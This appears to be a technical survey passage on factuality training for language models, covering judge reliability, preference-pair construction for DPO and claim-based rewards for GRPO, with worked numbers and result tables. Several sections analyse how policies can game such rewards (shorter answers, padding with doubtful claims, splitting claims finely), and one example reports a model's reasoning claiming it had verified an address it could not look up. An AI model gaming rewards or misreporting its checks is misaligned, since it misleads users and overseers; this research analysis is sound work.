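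Combining several judges may not remove their errors, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, includes a test in which three models from different companies labelled 132 references as real or invented. The majority vote correctly labelled 97.5% of the 80 invented references but only 33% of the 52 real ones. The real references were unusually hard, since an earlier round of labelling had already mistaken them for invented ones, but the three separately trained models still mostly repeated that mistake.

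### Repeated runs and other evidence sources

A second run on the same answers often gives different labels. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers, so the runs differed before the judge had labelled anything. In a separate test, they used SAFE's procedure to score one model twice on 64 questions, and its average score differed by 1.5 points, which was within the margin of error. The average hides larger changes in single answers, which preference pairs depend on.

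Changing the evidence source affects precision much more than changing the splitter does. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims with the same judge, first against web search results and then against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote full answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and 27% of the claims received a different verdict. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that the article supported. Most of the splitters that Wanner and colleagues tested changed average precision by about two points at most.

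The Wikipedia labels also had a different pattern of errors. Where the annotators agreed on what the Wikipedia passages showed, 76% of the judge's acceptances and 78% of its rejections were correct. A developer who changes the evidence source therefore needs to audit the labels again.

*FactAlign* (2024) seems to contradict this. It replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE and reports very little effect. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. But a correlation ignores the overall level, so it would still be perfect if the switch halved the number of supported claims in every answer. The modified program could also search more than one article, and the questions were about LongFact's objects, which Wikipedia may cover better than it covers little-known people.

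A developer who only wants to rank answers can tolerate a change that lowers every score equally. On biographies the change was unequal, and two of the trained models moved from below the untrained one to above it. Both answers in a preference pair should at least go through the same version of the pipeline with the same source.

### How often errors reverse a pair

Suppose two answers contain 20 claims each, with 16 true in the first and 14 in the second. The judge accepts 85% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The expected number of accepted claims is $16\times0.85+4\times0.05=13.8$ for the first answer and $14\times0.85+6\times0.05=12.2$ for the second. The better answer leads by 1.6 accepted claims on average, but the lead varies from pair to pair.

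If the judge's errors are independent, the variance of the lead is the sum of the variances of all 40 verdicts:

$$30\times0.85\times0.15+10\times0.05\times0.95=4.3$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 2.07. Under a normal approximation with a mean lead of 1.6, the worse answer has about a 16% chance of winning (a lead below −0.5) and about a 14% chance of tying (a lead between −0.5 and 0.5). The judge therefore puts the pair in the right order only 70% of the time. The next table varies the second answer.

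| True claims out of 20 | Expected acceptances | Right order | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 15 | 13.8 and 13.0 | 56% | 18% | 27% |
| 16 and 14 | 13.8 and 12.2 | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| 16 and 12 | 13.8 and 10.6 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| 16 and 10 | 13.8 and 9.0 | 98% | 1% | under 1% |

A harsher judge does worse. If it rejects 40% of true claims and accepts 2% of false ones, the rates worked out above for a precision of 0.35, it would reverse about 27% of the pairs in which one response has 16 true claims and the other has 14.

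Real labelling errors are not independent, which can make the comparison between two answers more or less accurate. If both answers give the same correct birth year and the judge wrongly rejects it in both, each loses one point and their order stays the same. But if one answer makes five overlapping claims about a degree that the source doesn't mention, it loses five points for a single gap in the evidence. Labelling a few hundred pairs of answers by hand would show which effect is stronger. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer affect training differently from random errors.

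### Before training on the labels

If most of the errors found in an audit are false rejections, as in the audit of VeriScore, spot-checking rejections is the best use of people's time. By checking 100 rejections, they can estimate the share that are wrong to within about 9 percentage points, and by checking about 350, to within 5. They still need to check a smaller sample of acceptances, because a lenient judge's mistakes would be among those.

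It also helps to record "no evidence found" separately from "contradicted", even if the reward later treats them alike. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had at least one page to read for all but two of the 1,913 claims, and they found that the evidence refuted 250 claims and couldn't settle another 559. A developer can then send the unsettled claims to a second source, as BAFE does, before deciding how to score them.

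Finally, the developer should drop pairs whose scores are close. In the example with 16 and 14 true claims, discarding only ties leaves 18% of the remaining pairs in the wrong order. Requiring a lead of at least three accepted claims cuts this to about 7% but keeps only 36% of the pairs, so the developer has to sample more answers to get the same amount of training data.

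## Building preference pairs from labelled claims

DPO learns from pairs, so a developer with a set of scored answers has to decide which of them to compare. Tian and colleagues compared all of them. They sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1.0, scored each answer from its labels, and formed a pair from every two answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. Only ties dropped out. For $m$ questions with $n$ answers each and $k$ ties, the number of pairs is

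$$m\binom{n}{2}-k$$

Ten biographies of each of 296 people yielded up to 13,320 pairs. In a second experiment, six answers to each of 900 medical questions yielded up to 13,500. Before DPO, the model was fine-tuned on all the sampled answers, whatever their scores, and the resulting model served as the reference model.

This method, called FactTune, has two versions. One takes its labels from Wikipedia and the other from the model's confidence. The table shows their results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 59 new people and 50 new medical conditions. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own version of the model, trained on human preferences.

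| Model | Biographies: true / false claims | Precision | Medical answers: true / false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia labels | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| FactTune, confidence labels | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training on the Wikipedia labels reduced errors and added detail. Training on the confidence labels reduced errors in biographies about as much, but the model gave slightly fewer true claims than before. The model trained on Wikipedia labels had a 58% lower share of false claims than Llama-2-Chat in biographies and a 40% lower share in medical answers.

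Developers who start with a finished chatbot should expect smaller gains. When Tian and colleagues started with Llama-2-Chat, training on Wikipedia-based labels raised precision from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label claims against Wikipedia and to grade the final answers, so the model could have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To check this, they hired people to count the facts and errors in Llama-1's answers, using the relevant Wikipedia article.

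| Llama-1 answers | Graded by | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The judge's scores for biographies were about eight points too high both before and after training, so it measured the gain correctly. People also found a gain on medical questions, but it was only about two thirds as large as the judge's estimate.

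Training also changed the writing style. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. The pairs rank answers only by their claims, so training on them doesn't reward a readable order.

### Filtering the pairs

Comparing every answer with every other favours short answers. An answer that leaves out doubtful statements is usually both shorter and more precise, so the preferred answers in the training set tend to be shorter than the rejected ones. Training on these pairs with DPO can therefore make the policy's answers much shorter.

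Chen and colleagues therefore keep at most one pair per question. Of all the pairs that ten sampled answers allow, they take the one with the largest gap in factual precision, provided that it meets two conditions:

$$P_w-P_l>0.1,\qquad \left|1-\frac{L_w}{L_l}\right|\le 0.1$$

Here $P_w$ and $L_w$ are the precision and length of the preferred answer, and $P_l$ and $L_l$ are those of the rejected one. If no pair meets both conditions, the question is dropped.

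Suppose the policy gives four answers to one question. Answer A has a precision of 0.90 and 300 words, B has 0.75 and 310 words, C has 0.95 and 150 words, and D has 0.80 and 290 words. They form six pairs.

| Preferred over rejected | Gap in precision | Difference in length | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 0.20 | 52% | No |
| C over D | 0.15 | 48% | No |
| A over B | 0.15 | 3% | Yes |
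| A over D | 0.10 | 3% | No, the gap must exceed 0.1 |
| C over A | 0.05 | 50% | No |
| D over B | 0.05 | 6% | No |

If all six pairs are used, the short answer C wins three times, more than any other answer, and half of the pairs teach the policy to prefer an answer half as long. Using only the pair with the largest gap would be worse, because that pair is C over B. The length condition leaves only A over B, two answers of nearly equal length that differ mainly in how much of their content is true.

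Chen and colleagues got 3,700 pairs from about 4,000 questions, so the conditions excluded few questions. The conditions don't remove the length signal completely, since the preferred answer could still be up to 10% shorter in every pair. A developer can check for this by comparing the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Because the filter keeps only pairs of about equally long answers, it also prevents the policy from learning that a short answer like C may be the right one when the policy knows little about a subject.

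Keeping one pair per question seems to lose little. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of pairing four sampled answers. Pairing only the most and least precise answers gave 3,315 pairs, while keeping every pair that differed in precision by at least 0.2 gave 5,126. Biographies from the two models had a precision of 44.9% and 45.0% respectively, and the model trained on fewer pairs did slightly better on a helpfulness test.

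### Adding factuality pairs to ordinary preferences

Training a chatbot on factuality alone makes it worse at following instructions. FLAME, Lin and colleagues' method, keeps the ordinary preference pairs and adds a separate set for fact-seeking questions.

Lin and colleagues began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model sampled answers to a large set of instructions and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer followed its instruction. They used these ratings to build the ordinary preference pairs. For fact-seeking instructions, a judge with retrieved evidence also measured each answer's factual precision, and the most and least precise answers formed an extra pair. They discarded this pair if the two answers' instruction-following ratings differed by more than 0.5, so that it would not reward an answer for being accurate but unhelpful, or the reverse.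 They then trained the model on both sets of pairs in one DPO run.

FLAME also changes the fine-tuning before DPO. For fact-seeking instructions, it replaces the human-written answers with ones from the pre-trained model, which contain less information that the model doesn't know. The table reports the two changes separately. The win rate is the share of 805 general tasks on which an automatic rater preferred the model to the one in the first row. "Alpaca Fact" is the 241 fact-seeking requests among those tasks, and FAVA is a set of 141 other requests for information.

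| Fine-tuning answers | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies: precision | Alpaca Fact: precision | FAVA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Ordinary | 50.0% | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Human and model | Ordinary | 50.4% | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Human and model | Both (FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

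Training on factuality pairs alone made the model more precise, but its win rate fell to 40.8%. Using both sets of pairs avoided that drop. On biographies, adding the factuality pairs raised precision by 1.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the fine-tuning, while changing the fine-tuning raised it by 3.0 to 4.0 points. The factuality pairs helped more on the two sets of general requests, where they raised precision by 3.4 to 4.8 points.

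The full method still doesn't undo the harm that ordinary preference training does to biographies. Before any preference training, the model fine-tuned on both kinds of answers had a precision of 49.5%, higher than FLAME's final 47.9%. The final model's biographies contain more true claims (25.9 against 19.9) but also many more false ones (28.5 against 19.5). FLAME's code is not public, as Amatya and colleagues note, so other groups can't easily check these figures.

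Lin and colleagues also tried merging the two scores. They added five times the precision to the helpfulness rating and paired the answers with the highest and lowest totals. This nearly doubled the number of pairs but changed the results very little. Precision on biographies was 45.1% and the win rate was 50.1%. Separate pairs are easier to inspect, so there is little reason to merge the scores.

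### Correcting existing preferences

Many developers already have a large set of preference pairs, some of which favour a false answer. For example, when a question asks for the capital of Australia, a rater may prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes F-DPO, a method that corrects such pairs.

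F-DPO labels whole answers, so it gives up the detail of claim-by-claim labels. An answer's label $h$ is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination, which is an invented or false statement. If the preferred answer has $h=1$ and the rejected one $h=0$, the program swaps them. After the swap, $\Delta h=h_l-h_w$ equals 1 for pairs that set a factual answer against a false one, and 0 for all others. The loss for one pair is

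$$\ell_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is again the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's. With $\Delta h=0$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\Delta h=1$, the policy must favour the factual answer by an extra margin $\lambda$ to reach the same loss.

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. With this margin, a pair keeps a large weight in the gradient long after the policy has learned to order it correctly, whereas in ordinary DPO the weight fades. For example, let $\beta=0.1$ and let $m$ be the difference between the two logarithms. In ordinary DPO, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(-0.1m)$, which is 0.5 at the start and under 0.01 once $m$ reaches 50. With the margin, it is proportional to $\sigma(10-0.1m)$, which starts near 1, only twice the ordinary value, but is still 0.99 when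 $m$ reaches 50. The margin also weakens the restraint that normally keeps the policy close to its starting model.

Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 public preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer. To create more pairs with a clear difference, they had a model insert plausible errors into some correct answers. After balancing, 45,000 pairs remained. They trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini also graded the results from 0 to 10, and the table gives the share of answers that scored below 5.

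| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, but it still left Gemma-2-2B worse than it began. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone reduced the rate of poor answers from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%.

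These results depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training data and graded the outcome. Its grades had a correlation of 0.8 with human grades on a sample. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which are scored against an answer key, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. That is better evidence that the method works, although a model that picks the right option more often won't necessarily write fewer false claims.

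Labels on whole answers are least useful when both answers contain errors. F-DPO then keeps the original preference, even if one answer has a single wrong date and the other is mostly false. Leaving such pairs out raised the rate of poor answers from 0.8% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B but lowered it from 8.2% to 6.2% for Qwen2-7B. A developer with claim-by-claim labels could instead rank the two answers in each pair by the share of their claims labelled true.

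### Making a pair by correcting an answer

The methods so far select pairs from answers that the policy wrote. A model can also list the errors in an answer and rewrite it without them, so that the original and the corrected version form a pair. In principle, this gives a cleaner training signal, because DPO compares the probabilities of the two answers and any opening words they share cancel out. The signal therefore comes only from the first correction onward.

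Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, use a loop that corrects each sentence before the model writes the next, because an early error often leads to others. In their example, the model writes that Shin Jea-hwan is an artistic gymnast, was born on November 2, 1998, and grew up in a family of travelling circus performers. The loop then has four steps:

1. The model picks out the details that could be wrong, here the occupation, the date and the family.
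2. It turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether Shin Jea-hwan is an artistic gymnast.
3. It answers "true", "false" or "not enough information", either from search results or from its own knowledge.
4. It corrects details marked "false", rewrites the whole sentence if any detail lacks evidence, and checks the new sentence again.

If a sentence in a biography still lacks evidence after the rewrite, the loop keeps it but adds the warning "not sure".

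Kang and colleagues paired the loop's biography of each person, as the preferred answer, with 20 ordinary biographies sampled from the model, which gave 10,000 pairs. The rejected biographies are separate samples, not the loop's uncorrected drafts, so the pairs mostly lack the shared wording that should make correction pairs cleaner. The next table compares the loop's output with that of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat after training on these pairs. Without the loop or training, the model's precision was 36.8%.

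| Source of the preferred biographies | Their precision | Precision after training |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, checking from the model's own knowledge | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieved text in the prompt, no loop | 79.4% | 50.2% |
| Loop, checking with search results | 76.9% | 52.8% |
| Retrieved text in the prompt and the loop with search | 86.4% | 53.9% |

FactTune, which Kang and colleagues ran for comparison, reached 45.4%. Training captured the entire improvement when the loop used only the model's own knowledge, but no more than about 40% when the loop used search.

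Even so, the gains with search are surprising, because in Lin and colleagues' pilot study precision fell sharply when the model was trained to prefer looked-up biographies to its own. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found the same problem with a different model and different questions. They gave the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%, whereas training on pairs written entirely without a document raised it to 77.5%. The model trained with the document-based answers wrote more than twice as many sentences as the original, and the number of false ones nearly tripled, from 476 to 1,347. It had apparently learned to write at the length and level of detail that a document allows.

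Kang and colleagues report precision but not the number of claims, so their trained models may have become more precise by making fewer claims. They also started from a chat model, while Lin and colleagues started from a pre-trained one. Neither difference clearly explains why the same kind of pair helped in one study and did serious harm in two. Until the cause is known, corrections from the model's own knowledge are the safer choice, and a developer who uses search should first test its effect in a small training run, counting true and false claims separately.

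### Keeping the labels on the sentences

All the pairs described so far reduce an answer's labels to one comparison between whole answers. Sentence-level methods instead use the labels to decide which parts of an answer to encourage.

*FactAlign* does this with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). For a sentence $s_i$ that follows the question $x$ and the earlier sentences $s_{<i}$, let

$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

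The sentence is good if the judge supports every claim in it, and bad otherwise. Apart from weights that balance the two kinds, its loss is

$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\beta_f(r_i-z_0)\big) & \text{if } s_i \text{ is good}\\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta_f(z_0-r_i)\big) & \text{if } s_i \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

where $z_0$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model on average. Training therefore raises the probability of good sentences relative to this average movement and lowers that of bad ones. KTO suits this purpose because it needs no pairs, and two biographies rarely contain matching sentences that could form them.

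The total loss adds twice the average sentence loss to an ordinary KTO loss on whole answers. A whole answer counts as good if its $F_1$ score, which combines precision and detail (measured as recall), exceeds 0.75 with $K=100$. This is a demanding target for detail. An answer with 50 claims, all true, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67 and counts as bad, while an answer with 120 claims, 35 of them false, counts as good. Training also includes general preference data and runs for three rounds, each with new questions and new answers from the current policy.

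The following results for the two-billion-parameter Gemma show what each part adds.

| Training | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 77.4% | 61.7% |
| General preferences | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| The same, plus labels on whole answers | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus labels on sentences | 78.4% | 77.1% |
| The same, for three rounds | 79.6% | 86.5% |

General preference data made the answers less precise, and labels on whole answers recovered only half of the lost precision. Adding sentence labels raised precision above its starting point. Most of the final rise in $F_1$ came from longer answers, because the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135 while precision rose by 2.2 points. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 gained more precision, from 71.9% to 78.5%, with 9% more claims. However, when Amatya and colleagues tested the released version of that model, its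 $F_1$ was only 2.7 points above the original model's, compared with 7.3 in the paper.

Mask-DPO keeps the pairs and leaves some sentences out of the loss. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the ones before it, so the DPO loss can be split by sentence. Gu and colleagues count only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

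$$\ell_{\text{Mask}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true}(y_w)} r_i-\beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false}(y_l)} r_j\Big)$$

Mask-DPO masks false sentences in the preferred answer so that training doesn't encourage them, and true sentences in the rejected answer so that training doesn't penalize them. To build each pair, it samples several answers to a question and scores them by their share of true sentences, as judged by ANAH-v2. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. It drops any pair in which the preferred answer has no true sentences or the rejected answer has no false ones, because the mask would leave nothing to learn from in that answer.

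Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 8,000 questions and tested on 177 new ones, with its answers graded by both ANAH-v2 and FActScore. It was also tested on biographies, which the training did not cover.

| Model | New questions, ANAH-v2 | New questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
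| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels, no mask | 68.4% | 23.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 / 15.2 |

The last two rows differ only in the mask, which adds 9.1 points when scored by ANAH-v2, the judge that also labelled the training data, but only 2.1 when scored by FActScore. On biographies, Mask-DPO halved the number of false claims but also removed more than a quarter of the true ones. FactTune's precision was only 1.4 points lower, and its biographies kept most of their detail.

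Mask-DPO also did better when its training questions covered more topics. It reached 65.0% by ANAH-v2's count with three questions on each of 894 topics, and 69.0% with the same number of questions spread over 2,682 topics, one on each. A developer with a fixed budget for labels should therefore cover as many topics as possible.

A sentence is still a coarse unit, because many sentences mix true and false claims. The faulty biography opens with a sentence that says Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and calls him a flutist. Both methods treat the whole sentence as false, so they also discourage the policy from naming Paris, which is correct. Masking single claims would require knowing which words of the answer state each one. Most extraction prompts lose this information because they have claims rewritten to stand alone. The probe that Prasad and colleagues trained to find the words of a claim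 could supply it.

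## Computing rewards from labelled claims during training

DPO learns from answers that the policy wrote before training began. As training changes the policy, it may start making errors that don't appear in the preference pairs. Online reinforcement learning keeps the labels up to date by having a judge label new answers from the current policy at every step. A formula then converts the labels into rewards for an algorithm such as GRPO.

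The developer gives up some control by computing rewards during training. A developer can inspect and filter a fixed set of preference pairs before training on it, but an answer generated during training changes the weights as soon as its labels arrive. An audit of the judge before training also covers only the starting model's answers, so the developer needs to repeat it on answers from later in the run.

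### Keeping the judge in step

GRPO can't compute an advantage until every answer in the group has its labels, so a slow judge leaves the training hardware idle. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and labelled them with their parallel version of VeriScore, which is fast but needs a lot of hardware. Their judge ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, compared with 40 for training the policy and generating its answers.

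A developer can also do the searching in advance. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025; a different group and a different Chen) ran a Google search for each training question, using a reference answer as the query, and stored up to ten web pages. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search picks passages from the stored pages, so labelling needs no web search. However, pages found for the reference answer may not mention what another answer claims.

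In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also stored verdicts when they trained a medical model for the Chinese company Baichuan. Different answers to one medical question repeat many of the same claims in different words. The researchers' program therefore looks for an identical earlier claim, then for one with a similar meaning, and searches the web only if it finds neither. The share of claims it could label with a stored verdict rose from under 40% early in training to about 80%. But a search by meaning can confuse two claims that differ only in a drug's dose and return the wrong verdict. GPT-5 was too slow at extracting the claims, so the team trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate it.

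### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Factual precision is the obvious reward, but a policy can raise it by saying less or by reciting true facts that don't answer the question. Chen and colleagues therefore add two terms:

$$R(y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims in the policy's answer $y$ (written $S$ in the earlier formulas) and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further claim add less than the one before. For the third, the starting model writes an answer, $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and judges whether $y$ or $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is better. This term is $\mu$ if $y$ wins and 0 otherwise.

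The policy has to write its reasoning and then its answer in separate marked sections, and only the claims in the answer count. If the format is wrong, the reward is −1.

Chen and colleagues applied this to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, after fine-tuning it on reasoning examples. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

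| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO, λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| The same, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| The same, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the headline result (fourth row), the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 points and detail rose by 23%. In that run $\lambda$ was 0, so the reward contained no explicit term for detail. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 produced 88% more supported claims than the original model, but GPT-4o then preferred the original model's answers more often than not.

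Supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, a set of especially hard questions, but hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA. In a sample question about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model's answer names a founder and gives 1738 as the founding year. The trained model's answer gives 1736, names no founder and adds the street address. Its reasoning includes a statement that the model has verified the address before, although it cannot look anything up.

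Labelling during training added almost nothing to precision here, since DPO had already reached 67.8%. The difference is in the win rate. The third term probably accounts for much of it, since a GRPO run with precision as its only reward won just 43.5% of its comparisons, not far above DPO. All these figures depend on automatic judges, and Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results.

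### Three answers under one formula

Suppose the policy gives three answers to a question. The judge labels as supported 18 of the 20 claims in answer A, all 5 in B, and 30 of the 50 in C. The next table leaves out the third term and uses natural logarithms.

| Answer | Plain precision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (18 of 20) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 3.80 | +0.12 |
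| B (5 of 5) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.63 | −0.02 |
| C (30 of 50) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 4.02 | −0.10 |

B, the shortest answer, scores highest on plain precision. A scores highest with $\lambda=0.1$, and C scores highest with $\lambda=1$ despite its 20 unsupported claims. C overtakes A once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.55.

Each advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward of 1.03, as in the variant of GRPO that Chen and colleagues use. Training would make A more probable and C less probable, and would barely change the probability of B.

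The 1 in the denominator also gives a small bonus for detail. An answer with 5 claims, all of them supported, scores only 5/6, while one with 20 would score 20/21. This bonus puts A above B even at $\lambda=0$, and it may help explain why detail rose in the headline run.

Another way to read a reward is to ask how sure the policy should be of a claim before adding it. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge will support the new claim. With $\lambda=0$, the expected reward rises if

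$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

To be worth adding to answer A, a claim must have at least an 86% chance of being supported. For answer C, 59% is enough, because the threshold is lower when the existing answer is less accurate. The detail term lowers the threshold further, for A to 77% at $\lambda=0.1$ and to 40% at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=1$, the policy can therefore raise its expected reward by adding claims that are more likely wrong than right.

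### A fixed cost for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, set the threshold directly. Their reward is

$$R(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}(z_k-\varepsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the main experiments $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, so a correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one costs 0.6. Adding a claim pays if its chance of being correct is above 60%, however good the rest of the answer is. Answer A scores $18-0.6\times20=6$, B scores 2 and C scores 0.

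Because this is a sum and not an average, long answers can score well if they stay above the threshold. An answer with 45 correct claims out of 60 would score 9 and beat A, though its precision is only 75%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 1 removes any reward for correct claims, and Liu and Wang found that the policy then became conservative and covered fewer of the relevant facts. A value of 0.6 gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and coverage among those they tried between 0 and 1.

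The policy also splits its own answer into claims. It reasons about the question, then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The judge can check this list without a separate splitting step, but the policy now controls how finely its answer is split. The reward drops to −1 if automatic checks find that the claims stray from the question, can't be verified or don't match the reasoning. None of these checks tests for overlap between claims, so a policy could still receive 0.4 for "Ma was born" and another 0.4 for "Ma is a musician".

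Before this stage, Liu and Wang train the policy to give honest confidence scores. They use DPO on pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence scores. The scores in the preferred output are corrected to match VeriScore's labels. Afterwards, a model writes the final answer using only the claims with a confidence of at least 0.8. Accuracy rose at both stages, though much less at the second.

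| Llama 3.1 8B | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before confidence training | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| After confidence training | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| After training on the reward above | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The reward contributed between 0.4 and 1.9 points. Most of the improvement came from the confidence training, and presumably from the filter, which works better when the scores are informative. Liu and Wang also compare their results with the 77.1% that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reached on FactBench, but that figure covers all the claims that VeriScore finds in a finished answer, while Liu and Wang's covers only the claims that remain after the filter shortens a list written by the policy.

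Liu and Wang also tried teaching accuracy and confidence with one reward. The policy learned to express high confidence in almost every claim, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. They give two reasons. First, correct claims came to outnumber wrong ones, so high confidence was usually justified. Second, GRPO compares whole answers, which differ far more in how many claims are correct than in how well the confidence scores match the claims' correctness.

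### One contradiction fails the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues went the other way and did without separate claims. Their judge reads the question, the answer and the retrieved passages in one call and looks for contradictions. The reward, which they call the binary retrieval-augmented reward, is

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the judge finds no contradiction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

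This method processes answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward. It also does not penalize claims for lacking evidence. A scores 0 if the passages contradict one of its two unsupported claims, but if they mention neither claim, A scores 1, the same as B.

Adding a claim never raises this reward, and any risk of contradiction lowers the expected reward. The penalty for moving away from the starting model therefore has to keep answers detailed. In one experiment, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers when the researchers set the coefficient of that penalty to 0.001, and 0.003 prevented this. They nevertheless used 0.001 in their main run with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, so a safe value probably depends on the model.

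The table below gives the results for that model. The first column of figures averages the results on biographies and another set of long answers. The second comes from AlpacaEval, a general test in which an automatic rater compares answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO on VeriScore labels | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
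| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

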